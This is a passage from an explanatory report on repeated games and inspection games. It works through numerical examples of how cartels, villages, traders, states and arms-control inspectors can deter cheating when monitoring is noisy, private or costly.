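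Small, continuous fluctuations cause the same trouble. Suppose cheating lowers the year's average catch by one standard deviation of its natural variation, with the other numbers unchanged. By the same calculation, annual reviews can preserve about 95% of the value of cooperation, monthly reviews about 57%, and weekly reviews none. Random variation hides more of the effect of cheating over a shorter period, so the villages can limit false alarms only by responding to extremely low readings alone. As reviews become more frequent, such readings become so rare that even the loss of all future cooperation is too small a penalty to deter cheating.

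Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove a stronger result about cartels in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007). Two firms sell the same product, choose how much to produce, and see a market price that depends only on their total output and random noise. If the firms can react quickly and information arrives continuously instead of in jumps, they can't collude at all. Treating the firms differently or letting them pay each other doesn't help, since the price doesn't show which of them produced too much.

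When firms in a cartel can respond quickly, a cheat has less time to profit. But the firms also end up acting on each small piece of noisy news, and the resulting mistakes cancel out all the gains from colluding. Wolitzky notes that this result covers strategies based only on public information. Rahman showed in 2014 that firms can collude in this setting if they can also act on private information.

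### A limit on any agreement with noisy evidence

These examples each use a particular scheme, and a cleverer one might do better. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit that applies to every Nash equilibrium:

gain from deviating ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ]

The gain is the extra one-round payoff from cheating, which equals g for a village that breaches an otherwise perfect agreement. Payoff variance is how much the player's payoffs vary during the agreement. All three quantities are averages over the whole relationship, with later rounds counting for less. The limit holds whether the players see the same evidence or different evidence, and even if a neutral mediator collects all of it and privately tells each player what to do.

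Sugaya and Wolitzky measure detectability with the χ²-divergence, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For each possible signal, take its probability under compliance minus its probability after the deviation, square the difference, and divide by the probability under compliance. Then add up the results. For the test with h = 0.9 and f = 0.05:

alarm: (0.05 − 0.9)²/0.05 = 14.45

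no alarm: (0.95 − 0.1)²/0.95 ≈ 0.76

detectability ≈ 15.2

The alarm contributes nearly all of the detectability because alarms are rare under compliance. If the hit rate were 95% and the false-alarm rate 10%, the difference would still be 85 percentage points, but detectability would fall to about 8. If the two rates were equal, detectability would be zero, which gives the earlier impossibility result for undetectable breaches.

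The limit depends on payoff variance because noisy evidence deters cheating only if payoffs sometimes change in response to it, even when everyone complies. In the example, δ/(1 − δ) is 9, so deterring a gain of 0.5 requires a variance of at least 0.25/(9 × 15.2), or about 0.0018. If the villages always either cooperate fully or not at all, they must lose at least about 0.2% of the value of cooperation. The tolerant grim trigger loses 2.9%, so the limit doesn't rule out a better scheme.

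The limit is tighter when the evidence is weaker. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider a prisoner's dilemma in which g and ℓ are both 1 and each player's action produces a separate signal. At δ = 0.9, the players' average payoff can't exceed 0.87 if each signal is right 60% of the time, or 0.5 if each is right 55% of the time.

The proof has three steps:

1. To deter a deviation, the player's expected future payoff must fall by enough to offset the gain. This fall comes from signals becoming more or less likely, and from the future being better after some signals than after others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed the square root of detectability times the variance of the future payoff. With future payoffs measured as averages per round, the evidence from each round must therefore create a variance of at least ((1 − δ)/δ)² × gain²/detectability.
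2. Differences in promised future payoffs must eventually become differences in actual payoffs, and discounting means this can't be put off for long. Adding up the variance created in every round gives a minimum for the variance of the payoffs themselves.
3. Jensen's inequality turns this sum into a statement about averages over the whole relationship. Rearranging it gives the limit.

The weight of the future, δ/(1 − δ), appears inside the square root because the same future has to provide incentives in every round. If the whole future could depend on each round's evidence, the weight would be outside. Wolitzky explains this with a review strategy. A review can usefully last about 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or 100 when δ is 0.99. Random variation in the number of alarms grows with the square root of the review's length, so over 100 rounds the chance that one breach changes the outcome is at most on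 the order of one in ten. A future that is 100 times as important as the present therefore provides incentives only about 10 times as strong.

This limit explains the earlier result that cooperation is impossible when detectability is too small compared with 1 − δ. That result also included a partial converse, that cooperation is possible when detectability is large enough compared with 1 − δ. The converse covers almost any outcome that is better for all the players than the equilibria of the one-round game, but it requires public evidence with a separate, independent signal about each player, and no signal can be too rare compared with 1 − δ. A more general version of the theorem requires only that deviations by different players leave sufficiently different evidence. A single shared alarm doesn't meet that condition, so the villages' 2.9% loss can persist however patient they become.

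The necessary and sufficient conditions are far apart. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with very short rounds, an average payoff of 0.9 requires a ratio of detectability to 1 − δ of at least 2, but the proof that this payoff is achievable works only with a ratio of about 340. Shortening the rounds doesn't close this gap, because it reduces detectability and 1 − δ in roughly the same proportion.

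In larger groups, the same evidence has to cover more people. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies groups in which independent noise affects each member. It measures the evidence by its channel capacity, the most information it can carry, divided by the number of members. Cooperation is impossible if this figure is much smaller than the discount rate. A count of the whole lake's fish in broad bands has a fixed number of possible results, so it provides less information about each village as more villages share the lake.

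## What if the parties see different evidence or cannot identify the culprit?

When both villages see the same alarm, each knows what the other has seen, and they can start a punishment together. But parties often see different things. If cartel members can cut prices in secret, each firm sees only its own sales, which could be low because a rival cheated or because demand fell. The economist George Stigler described this problem in 1964, and game theorists now call it private monitoring. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) traces the difficulty of such games to the players' lack of shared information.

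### Why a village ignores a bad report

Wolitzky uses a two-round game to explain the problem. The first round is a prisoner's dilemma. Each village gets 2 if both comply and 0 if both breach. If only one breaches, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. The second round stands for the rest of the relationship. Each village chooses Good or Bad, and gets 3 if both choose Good, 1 if both choose Bad and 0 if they choose differently.

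If the villages see each other's moves, they can agree to comply in the first round and to choose Good in the second, or Bad if anyone breached. A village that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so the agreement holds.

Now suppose each village relies on its own scout, who is wrong 1% of the time. The scouts' mistakes are independent, and neither village hears the other's report. The villages try the same plan, and one complies but hears from its scout that the other breached. Under the plan, the other village was certain to comply, so the report must be a mistake. There is a 99% chance that the other village's scout correctly reported compliance, in which case that village will choose Good. Choosing Good is therefore worth 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 and choosing Bad is worth 0.01, so the village ignores its scout and chooses Good.

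The other village can work this out in advance, so it cheats, getting 3 in the first round and still getting 3 in the second. Better scouts don't help unless they are perfect, because even a one-in-a-million mistake is more likely than a breach that the plan rules out. Wolitzky shows that with independent mistakes, both villages breach in the first round of every strict equilibrium, where any player who changed strategy would be worse off.

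Hitoshi Matsushima proved a version for infinitely repeated games in 1991. As Wolitzky states it, the theorem makes these assumptions:

- The one-round game has a single equilibrium, and nobody randomises in it.
- The players' signals are independent, given what everyone did, and every signal can occur whatever they do.
- The players do not randomise in the repeated game.
- If two histories leave a player with the same beliefs about what the other has done and seen, the player behaves the same way after both.

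The players then repeat the one-round equilibrium forever, which in the prisoner's dilemma means permanent breach. Nobody reacts to the first round's signals, so everyone does what is best in that round alone. The same argument then applies to the second round, and so on.

### Making a bad report believable

One way around this problem is for the scouts to make the same mistakes. In the second round of the example, a village should choose Bad only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will too. Scouts who make independent mistakes can't provide that assurance, but scouts whose mistakes come mostly from the same fog might. George Mailath and Stephen Morris generalised this idea. In Wolitzky's rough summary, strict equilibria based on public evidence survive when the evidence is only almost public, as long as players look back a limited number of rounds. Players using a grim trigger look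 back to the first round, so the result doesn't cover that strategy.

The villages could also breach occasionally, so that a report of a breach might be true. Suppose each breaches 5% of the time and chooses Bad afterwards. In 1,000 games, a scout correctly reports a breach about 50 times and falsely reports one about 10 times. A village that complied and hears of a breach should now be about 84% sure that the report is true, which is enough for it to choose Bad.

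But a village will randomise only if complying and breaching give it exactly the same expected payoff. In this example, the villages can arrange that by holding a public lottery under which, 46% of the time, they choose Good whatever their scouts reported. Each then gets about 4.77 over the two rounds. Full cooperation would give 5, and breaching in the first round before choosing Good would give 3. Tadashi Sekiguchi showed in 1997 that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can get close to full cooperation with strategies of this general type if monitoring is almost perfect. Wolitzky calls such constructions delicate and hard to generalise.

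### Strategies that do not depend on beliefs

Belief-free strategies avoid the guesswork by making each village indifferent between complying and breaching at all times, whatever it thinks the other has seen. Wolitzky constructs one for the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma, with temptation g and a loss of ℓ from complying alone. Each village is privately either friendly or hostile:

- A friendly village complies. If its scout reports a breach, it turns hostile with probability x.
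- A hostile village breaches. If its scout reports compliance, it turns friendly with probability z.

Let F be the value of facing a friendly village, H the value of facing a hostile one, and e the chance that a scout is wrong. Against a friendly village, the two choices are worth

comply: 1 + δ[F − ex(F − H)]

breach: 1 + g + δ[F − (1 − e)x(F − H)].

They are equal when δ(1 − 2e)x(F − H) = g. Against a hostile village, they are worth

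comply: −ℓ + δ[H + (1 − e)z(F − H)]

breach: δ[H + ez(F − H)],

which are equal when δ(1 − 2e)z(F − H) = ℓ.

If the scouts are never wrong, F is 1/(1 − δ) and H is 0, so x = g(1 − δ)/δ, the same as the earlier detection threshold, and z = ℓ(1 − δ)/δ. With g and ℓ both at 1 and δ at 0.9, x and z are both 11%. If the scouts' error rate, e, is 5%, x and z rise to about 14%, F is 9.4 and H is 0.6. Two villages that start out friendly therefore keep 94% of the value of full cooperation. Their loss per round is ge/(1 − 2e), the same as the formula for a shared alarm gives with the same error rates.

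Both villages start out friendly under this strategy, so a report of a breach in the first round must be false. Oddly, a village that hears one is still supposed to turn hostile 14% of the time. It is willing to do so only because it expects to do equally well either way. Wolitzky asks why small changes in taste wouldn't determine its choice instead, and notes that theorists don't fully understand whether belief-free equilibria survive such changes.

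*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2022) proves that two sufficiently patient players can still cooperate when their evidence is private, provided each can receive enough different signals. This folk theorem holds for all but exceptional kinds of private evidence, and the players don't need to talk or use a public lottery. A 2011 draft with the same title claims the result for any number of players. In that draft's two-player version, six possible signals per player are enough when each player has two actions.

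The draft divides the game into long phases. At the start of each phase, every player is indifferent between a generous strategy and a harsh one, so nobody has to guess at that point what the others have seen. During a phase, players reason about one another's evidence and send messages through their actions. The theorem shows what is possible in principle, but real parties who behave like this would be hard to find.

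### What if nobody knows exactly how patient the parties are?

The indifference also depends on the discount factor. Suppose the villages use the two-state strategy with x and z set for a δ of 0.9, and their scouts are wrong 5% of the time. A village whose δ is slightly higher would rather comply in every round, even when the strategy requires it to punish, and one whose δ is slightly lower would rather breach in every round.

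*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* formalizes this weakness by proving that, if the players' private signals are independent, permanent breach is the only outcome in the prisoner's dilemma that the same strategies can sustain at every sufficiently high discount factor. Private evidence can affect what players do only if they are at some point indifferent between their actions, and no strategy can keep them indifferent across a range of discount factors.

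This result doesn't contradict Sugaya, who takes the discount factor as known. The result covers only independent signals, but parties who watch the same lake will often make related mistakes. Requiring one strategy to work for every high discount factor is also demanding, since a party usually has some idea of its own patience. But governments and firms include people with different time horizons, and an agreement that works only at one exact level of patience is unlikely to last.

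### Comparing reports

It is often easier for the parties to tell each other what they saw. If they respond only to these public reports, they don't have to guess at one another's evidence. In 1998, Olivier Compte proved a folk theorem of this kind, as did Michihiro Kandori and Matsushima. Sugaya's *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2012) needs only a condition called individual full rank, which requires the evidence to distinguish between each player's possible actions.

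The parties must also have no reason to lie. Suppose village A watches B, B watches C, and C watches A. Each scout has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and g is 0.5. If A reports that B cheated, B pays 0.59 to C. As in the earlier compensation scheme, this is just enough to deter B from cheating. A's report doesn't affect its own payoff, so A may as well tell the truth, however patient it is. But C gains if A accuses B, so C might offer A a bribe to do so.

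With only two villages, only the accuser is left to receive the payment, so it would profit from a false accusation. The villages would have to destroy the payment, which brings back the earlier loss of 2.9%. They could reduce this loss by reporting every few rounds instead of every round, for the same reason that delaying the results of a shared test helped.

Accusers may also fear retaliation. Wolitzky's survey describes how eBay once let buyers and sellers rate each other. In data from 2006 and 2007, sellers were especially likely to post a rating soon after the buyer did, and more so when both ratings were negative. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings, probably because buyers who had been cheated were afraid to complain.

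Comparing reports can reveal breaches that neither party could detect alone. Suppose two shops have agreed on a price, and each has a slow week half the time, whether or not one of them secretly cuts its price. While both keep the agreement, their weeks match (both slow or both busy) 90% of the time. If one cheats, they match only 50% of the time. Neither shop can detect the cheating from its own sales, so they can discover it only by comparing reports.

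If both shops announce their sales at the same time, a mismatch works as a shared alarm with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. An honest shop has good reason to tell the truth, because lying would cut its chance of a match from 90% to 10%. A shop that cheats can't raise its chance of a match by lying, because its own sales no longer indicate what the other shop will announce. With g at 0.5 and enough patience, the shops can keep 87.5% of the value of cooperation.

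Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, study Stigler's model, in which firms can't see their rivals' prices or sales. For a given discount factor, they find conditions under which a cartel can come close to perfect collusion if its members communicate, but always falls short by some minimum amount if they don't. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion for a broader class of games.

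Sugaya's folk theorem holds without communication, but it allows the players to be as patient as the strategy needs. Awaya and Krishna fix the players' patience first, and at any fixed level of patience, Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit on incentives still applies. A ban on communication can therefore matter a great deal for real parties, which is one reason for antitrust laws to forbid competitors to discuss prices.

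### Finding a culprit in a group

The honest members of a group may need to agree on who cheated before they can punish anyone. *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* studies when they can reach that agreement. It requires the cheater's identity to be common knowledge among them, which means that all the honest members know it, all know that they all know it, and so on.

The paper gives the example of a network in which each member can beep or stay silent, and a silent member can hear only whether at least one neighbour beeped. The group can reliably identify a culprit only if at least two members witness every breach and the news can reach everyone else by two separate routes. Otherwise, the others can't tell whether a lone witness or the accused is lying, or a member along the only route can change the message. The paper also proves that when the state of the game can be hidden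 from the players, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a group has a strategy that always exposes the culprit.

### Punishing everyone instead

A group can sometimes deter cheating without ever learning who cheated. Kandori in 1992 and Glenn Ellison in 1994 studied a town in which traders meet a random partner each day and play a prisoner's dilemma. Traders don't recognise one another, and each sees only what their own partner does. Under a contagion strategy, each trader complies until a partner cheats, then cheats every partner from the next day on. A single breach therefore spreads until everyone cheats, including the trader who started it. This threat can deter the first breach.

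Bad behaviour almost doubles each day at first, so it spreads quickly even in a large town. The figures in the table are for bad behaviour that spreads at its average speed, with g equal to 1.

| Traders | Honest partners a cheat can expect to exploit | Lowest discount factor that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.97 |

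In Kandori's version, a patient trader who has just been cheated might prefer to keep complying for a while, to stop the cheating from spreading and eventually harming them too. If victims don't pass the punishment on, the threat of it won't deter cheating. Ellison solved this by making the punishment milder, for example with a public lottery that occasionally restarts cooperation, so that a trader is exactly indifferent about starting the contagion. Once it has started, complying does less to protect cooperation because some other traders are already cheating, so a victim strictly prefers to pass the punishment on.

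These milder strategies can survive occasional accidents, but only if each trader's accidents are rare enough for the size of the town. If each of 1,000 traders has a 1% chance of cheating by mistake each day, the town has about ten accidents a day, and the contagion hardly ever stops.

### A few members who always cheat

Contagion has a worse problem if some traders always cheat. Wolitzky's survey reports a theorem for when each trader has a small, independent chance of being one of them. If the town is large enough and nobody recognises anyone, average payoffs are close to those of permanent mutual breach, however patient the other traders are.

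An ordinary trader can imitate a committed cheat with almost no consequence. If each of a town's 1,000 traders independently has a 1% chance of being a committed cheat, the chance of exactly ten such cheats is about 12.6%, and the chance of eleven is about 11.4%. When an ordinary trader starts cheating in a town with ten committed cheats, the town behaves like one with eleven. The other traders expected eleven nearly as much as ten, so they can hardly respond to the difference.

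Recognising partners helps if the same people meet often enough, because each pair can then keep its own two-party agreement. With a δ of 0.99 a day, future cooperation with any one partner is worth 11 today in a town of 10 traders, which outweighs a temptation of 1. In a town of 1,000, it is worth only about 0.1, because the same two people meet about once in a thousand days. According to the survey, if meetings are rare enough, recognition alone can't sustain cooperation when a small share of people are committed cheats.

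If partners tell each other what they think of everyone else in town, each conversation carries more information as the town grows. Wolitzky and Sugaya showed that this kind of gossip supports a folk theorem even in quite large groups. But gossip about a cheat is useless if the cheat can come back under a new name, as often happens online. Websites can respond by making newcomers accept worse terms until they have built up a record, though honest newcomers have to accept those terms too.

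*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) examines how well a short record of past behavior can support cooperation. Each player sees a few of a new partner's past actions, and a small share of players are committed to fixed strategies. Heller and Mohlin find that these committed players make both contagion and belief-free strategies unstable. Whether other strategies can sustain cooperation depends on whether players are more tempted to defect against a cooperator or against a defector.

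If g is greater than ℓ, players gain more by cheating someone who will comply than by cheating someone who will breach. They therefore have more reason to cheat a player with a clean record, which suggests that the player will comply. A player who always cheats gets a worse record and is treated better because of it. The only stable outcome is for all ordinary players to breach.

If ℓ is greater than g, players have more reason to breach against likely cheats. Cooperation can then survive if everyone sees at least two of a partner's past actions. Players comply if they see no breaches, breach if they see two or more, and sometimes breach if they see one.

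These predictions assume that players respond only to the record they see. If players can use more complicated strategies, Heller and Mohlin can rule out only full cooperation when g is greater than ℓ. They also find that cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma if the record shows how a person treated partners who complied but not how they treated partners who breached. People can then defend themselves against a cheat without damaging their own reputation.

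### How much evidence does a large group need?

Sugaya and Wolitzky's result on large groups implies that the evidence has to grow with the membership unless the members become more patient. Wolitzky's survey describes a simple way to provide enough evidence, which is to monitor a few randomly chosen members perfectly in each round. With g at 1 and δ at 0.9, the earlier detection threshold was 11%, so a fishing association that punishes only the boats it catches would have to check 12 boats out of 100 each season, or 112 out of 1,000. If the larger association can check only 12, its members need to be more patient, with a δ of about 0.99.

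Groups that can only reward or punish everyone together do much worse. In a fleet of 100 boats that each exceed their quota by accident 10% of the time, ten violations are normal, so an eleventh is very weak evidence of cheating. If the fleet punishes everyone whenever the count is slightly high, false alarms destroy most of the value of the agreement. If it waits for an extremely high count, one boat's cheating almost never determines whether punishment occurs. The survey shows that as the group grows, 1 − δ has to shrink almost exponentially for such punishments to work.

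Contagion also punishes everyone, yet it works with a million traders because each trader sees a partner's action perfectly and, in the basic model, honest traders never cheat by accident. A single breach therefore stands out, as it would not in a noisy total for the whole fleet.

### Should people pay to punish the cheats they catch?

If most cheating goes unnoticed, a group could punish more severely the few cheats it catches. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (Murase, 2024) studies this in a large population where people help strangers to earn a good reputation. The donor gives up c to help, and the recipient gains b. A person who refuses to help someone of good standing should lose theirs, but others sometimes mistake the refusal for help.

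Under a simple norm, people withhold help from anyone with a bad reputation, so a bad reputation costs b. Under a harsher norm, they also pay α to inflict a loss of β, so a bad reputation costs b + β. If D is the chance that others notice a refusal, and m is the chance that they record someone's reputation wrongly for some other reason, people prefer to help when

withholding help: (1 − 2m) × D × b > c

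punishing: (1 − 2m) × D × (b + β) > c.

With b = 3, c = 1, β = 3 and m = 1%, the simple norm works only if people notice more than 34% of refusals, while the harsher norm needs only 17%. With α = 1.2, the harsher norm gives an average payoff of 1.94, slightly below the 1.98 that the simple norm gives when it works. Murase finds that the simple norm is always better where it is stable, so giving up some of one's own payoff to punish others is worthwhile only when cheating is hard to see.

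The harsher norm lowers payoffs little here because nearly everyone keeps a good reputation, so people rarely have to punish anyone. If people recorded reputations wrongly 25% of the time, they would punish so many innocent people that the average payoff would fall to 0.45. At an error rate of one in three, the harsher norm would be worse than no cooperation. This explains why costly punishment was of little use in an earlier model by Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues, in which everyone observed actions perfectly but often misjudged reputations. Murase also assumes that everyone agrees on each person's reputation, and private evidence would make such agreement much harder.

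### Hiding behind a more suspicious party

Punishing everyone is not an option for a state that would pay a high price for hitting an innocent one. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study this problem with cyberattacks in mind. A defender sees an imperfect clue about whether an attack happened and who was behind it. It wants to retaliate, but only against the attacker. It can make three kinds of mistake:

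- It can miss an attack. Iran blamed faulty parts and its own engineers while the Stuxnet worm was destroying centrifuges at its Natanz nuclear site.
- It can see an attack that never happened. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian intrusion that turned out to be a test commissioned by the party's Michigan branch.
- It can blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, the United States suspected Iraq of breaking into military computers, and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before discovering that three teenagers were responsible.

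When a defender may blame the wrong attacker, each attacker's behavior affects the others. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more too. Attackers sometimes encourage defenders to blame someone else. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics.

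It follows that better evidence doesn't always deter more attacks. Baliga and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Each of the two has an equal chance of getting an opportunity to attack. At first, Iran's evidence looks like this:

| | No evidence | Points to Israel | Points to Saudi Arabia |
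|---|---|---|---|
| **Israel attacks** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Saudi Arabia attacks** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes half. Evidence that points to Israel is right 76% of the time, and evidence that points to Saudi Arabia is always right, so Iran retaliates in both cases. The threat of retaliation deters Israel and Saudi Arabia from attacks that would bring them only a small benefit.

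Now suppose Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi ones. If nobody changed their behaviour, evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia would be right only 38% of the time, so Iran would stop acting on it. Saudi Arabia would then attack at every opportunity. More of the evidence pointing to Israel would come from Saudi attacks, so it would be right only 62% of the time, and Iran would stop retaliating altogether. In the new equilibrium, Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

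Better identification can also make attacks more likely, even with only one possible attacker. Suppose the United States retaliates against North Korea when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and then learns that only North Korea uses a certain piece of code. Finding that code after an attack proves that North Korea was responsible, but its absence makes the server evidence less convincing than before. In Baliga and colleagues' numerical example, the chance of an attack rises from a quarter to a third.

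Other improvements always help in their model. Fewer false alarms make every remaining alarm more convincing. Detecting more attacks helps if the new evidence clearly identifies the attacker, or if it identifies attackers as well as the old evidence did. It can even help to stop detecting attacks that the defender could never attribute to the right attacker, because detecting them only confuses the evidence about everyone else.

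The harmful cases arise because the defender decides whether to retaliate after seeing the evidence. A defender that could bind itself to a plan in advance would deter more attacks. Baliga and colleagues find that the best plan may involve less retaliation, rather than more, when it is especially unclear who was responsible.

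## How should costly and imperfect inspections be used?

So far, this report has mostly treated the chance of detecting a breach as fixed for each monitoring method, such as a satellite, a scout or a fish count. In practice, someone has to decide how often to inspect, and each inspection costs money. Rahman's secret tests gave monitors who might otherwise stay idle a reason to look. This section assumes that inspectors always do their job once they arrive, but that they sometimes miss a breach and nobody can afford to send them everywhere all the time.

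### How often must an inspector look?

Suppose East has agreed not to stockpile a weapon, and West may send inspectors. East gets 0 if it complies, gains d from a breach that West misses, and loses b if West catches it. An inspection catches a breach with probability 1 − β, where β is the chance of missing it. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses these payoffs to describe arms control treaties. If West inspects with probability r, it catches a breach with probability r(1 − β), so breaching is worth

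d × [1 − r(1 − β)] − b × r(1 − β).

Complying is at least as good when this is no more than 0, or

r ≥ d/[(1 − β)(b + d)].

With d = 1, b = 4 and 1 − β = 0.5, the threshold is 1/(0.5 × 5), so West has to inspect 40% of the time. It then catches one breach in five. East would gain 1 four times out of five and lose 4 the other time, so breaching would gain it nothing on average. If an inspection had less than a one-in-five chance of catching a breach, West couldn't deter East even by inspecting every time.

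An inspector who watches several states has to visit the ones with more to gain from cheating more often. Suppose the inspectors can make one visit a year and also watch a third state, which would gain 1.5 from a breach. That state needs a visit 55% of the time, and East needs one 40% of the time. These add up to 95%, so one visit a year is just enough, but only if the third state gets more than half of the visits. An equal split would deter East but not the third state. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) studies this problem with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

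But d and b depend on politics, and nobody can measure them well. According to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), IAEA administrators have tried to set inspection effort by the detection probability, a purely technical figure, even for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

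### Why some breaches remain

Now suppose West loses 0.5 whenever it inspects. It loses 10 from a breach that goes unnoticed and 2 from one it catches. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

If West were sure that East would comply, it would save its money and stay at home, and East would then breach. If West were sure that East would breach, it would always inspect, and East would then comply. The only equilibrium is one in which both randomise. West inspects 40% of the time, which makes East indifferent. East breaches just often enough to make an inspection worth its cost. An inspection has a 50% chance of reducing the damage from a breach by 8, so East's breach probability q satisfies

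q × 0.5 × 8 = 0.5, or q = 12.5%.

East's penalty does not appear in this equation. If the penalty b rose from 4 to 9, West would need to inspect only 20% of the time, but East would still breach 12.5% of the time. Without a binding plan, a heavier penalty saves West money on inspections but does not make East breach less often.

This changes if the inspector keeps the fines, as on public transport. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks, the transport company checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who ride without paying equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.50 per check, the company checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% don't pay. Fines then exactly cover the cost of the checks. In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that the city's ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost.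 Avenhaus suspects that habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors, and that the inspectors didn't allow enough for differences in when and how often people travel.

### Announcing the plan in advance

West can do better by announcing its inspection plan and binding itself to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, pointed out that only the inspector can use this tactic, because a party that has promised to comply can't openly say how often it will cheat.

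Suppose West announces that a roulette wheel will decide each round, with a 41% chance of an inspection. A breach would now lose East 0.025 on average, so East always complies. West pays about 0.2 a round for inspections. Without the plan, inspections and breaches together cost it 1.25. East gets 0 either way. (At exactly 40% East would be indifferent. Theorists usually assume that it then complies, because West could always add a little more.)

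Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, use a similar model. When both sides choose at once, there are three possible equilibria, and none guarantees compliance. If the inspector commits to a strategy first, it can deter breaches with certainty, provided its inspections are accurate enough, and both sides generally gain.

The table shows how the accuracy of inspections matters, with the other numbers unchanged.

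| Chance that an inspection catches a breach | How often West inspects | How often East breaches without a binding plan | West's average loss without a plan | West's average loss with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 25% | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 40% | 12.5% | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 25% | 7.8% | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 20% | 6.3% | 0.63 | 0.10 |

West inspects less often as its inspections improve. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, lists this among several "paradoxes of information". Deterring East requires a 20% chance of catching it, and better inspectors can provide that with fewer visits. A government that visits less often after buying better equipment may therefore be enforcing the agreement just as firmly.

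The weak point of leadership is that it requires West to bind itself. Once East complies, every inspection wastes 0.5, and West would like to skip it. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, notes that the inspector therefore needs the power to commit itself. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, prefers not to assume that power unless someone can name the political mechanism that provides it.

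Avenhaus and Okada (1992) report in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that several international safeguards systems already work by leadership. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, governments agree on how often the IAEA inspects and provide the budget, so the inspectors don't decide each time whether a visit is worth the money.

Repetition can also make the plan self-enforcing if both sides can see the roulette wheel. West saves 0.5 once by skipping a visit. But if East then stops believing the plan and the two fall back on the equilibrium with breaches, West loses about 1.05 in every later round. So keeping to the plan is worthwhile for West if its discount factor is at least about 0.32, which is a fairly low threshold.

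### A fixed number of visits

Treaties may limit inspections to a fixed number instead of a percentage. In the early 1960s, talks on a nuclear test ban were reaching an impasse over this number, with the United States demanding seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offering three. O'Neill describes how the game theorists Harold Kuhn, Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler worked on the best use of such a quota. Each visit to the site of a suspicious event leaves the inspector fewer visits to deter a later breach, and the other side can also count how many remain.

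Say West has one inspection for three months, and it always catches a breach that takes place in the month of the visit. With d = 1 and b = 4 again, von Stengel's formulas give this plan:

- In the first month, inspect with probability 1/7.
- If the inspection is still unused in the second month, inspect with probability 1/6.
- If it is still unused in the third month, inspect for certain.

West keeps the inspection until the last month five times out of seven, because an inspection deters breaches only until it is used. East can expect to gain 2/7 from a single breach, whether it breaches at once or waits until after the inspection.

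If West binds itself to this plan, East complies while West still has an inspection and breaches once West has used it. This makes the chance of a breach 2/7, and West never catches one. A binding plan therefore prevents only the breaches that West might have caught.

Suppose instruments pick up twelve suspicious tremors a year, each of which could be a secret nuclear test. With the same payoffs and a binding plan, the chance that East will eventually be free to test is 22% with a quota of three inspections and about 0.1% with a quota of seven. These figures optimistically assume that a visit always reveals a test, but they suggest that the argument over three or seven inspections was substantive.

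Von Stengel also shows that the best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many breaches East is planning, if the penalty for each breach is proportional to the gain. This is useful because West doesn't know whether it has already missed a breach.

The quota itself causes much of the problem. If West instead inspected with an independent 20% chance each month, it would make only 0.6 visits on average in three months, and a breach would never be worth the risk. But about one time in ten it would need two or three visits, which a quota of one forbids. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public lottery to decide when they happen.

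Hiding the visits would also help. If West inspected in one randomly chosen month and East couldn't tell when, a breach in any month would have a one-in-three chance of being caught, which is more than enough to deter it. Avenhaus likewise finds that the inspected party does worse when it can't observe the inspections. Remote instruments may make hidden inspections possible, but it is hard to visit a site without the host noticing.

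### Thorough visits or frequent ones?

With the same budget, inspectors can make a few thorough visits or many light ones. Avenhaus and Krieger consider spent fuel stores next to European nuclear reactors. A store might hold 100 sealed casks, each containing more than enough plutonium for a bomb, so the inspectors have to notice even one broken seal. They check everything at the end of the year and can make up to three earlier visits to check a sample of the seals.

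Suppose they want the expected time between a theft and its discovery to be no more than six months, even if the operator chooses the worst possible moment.

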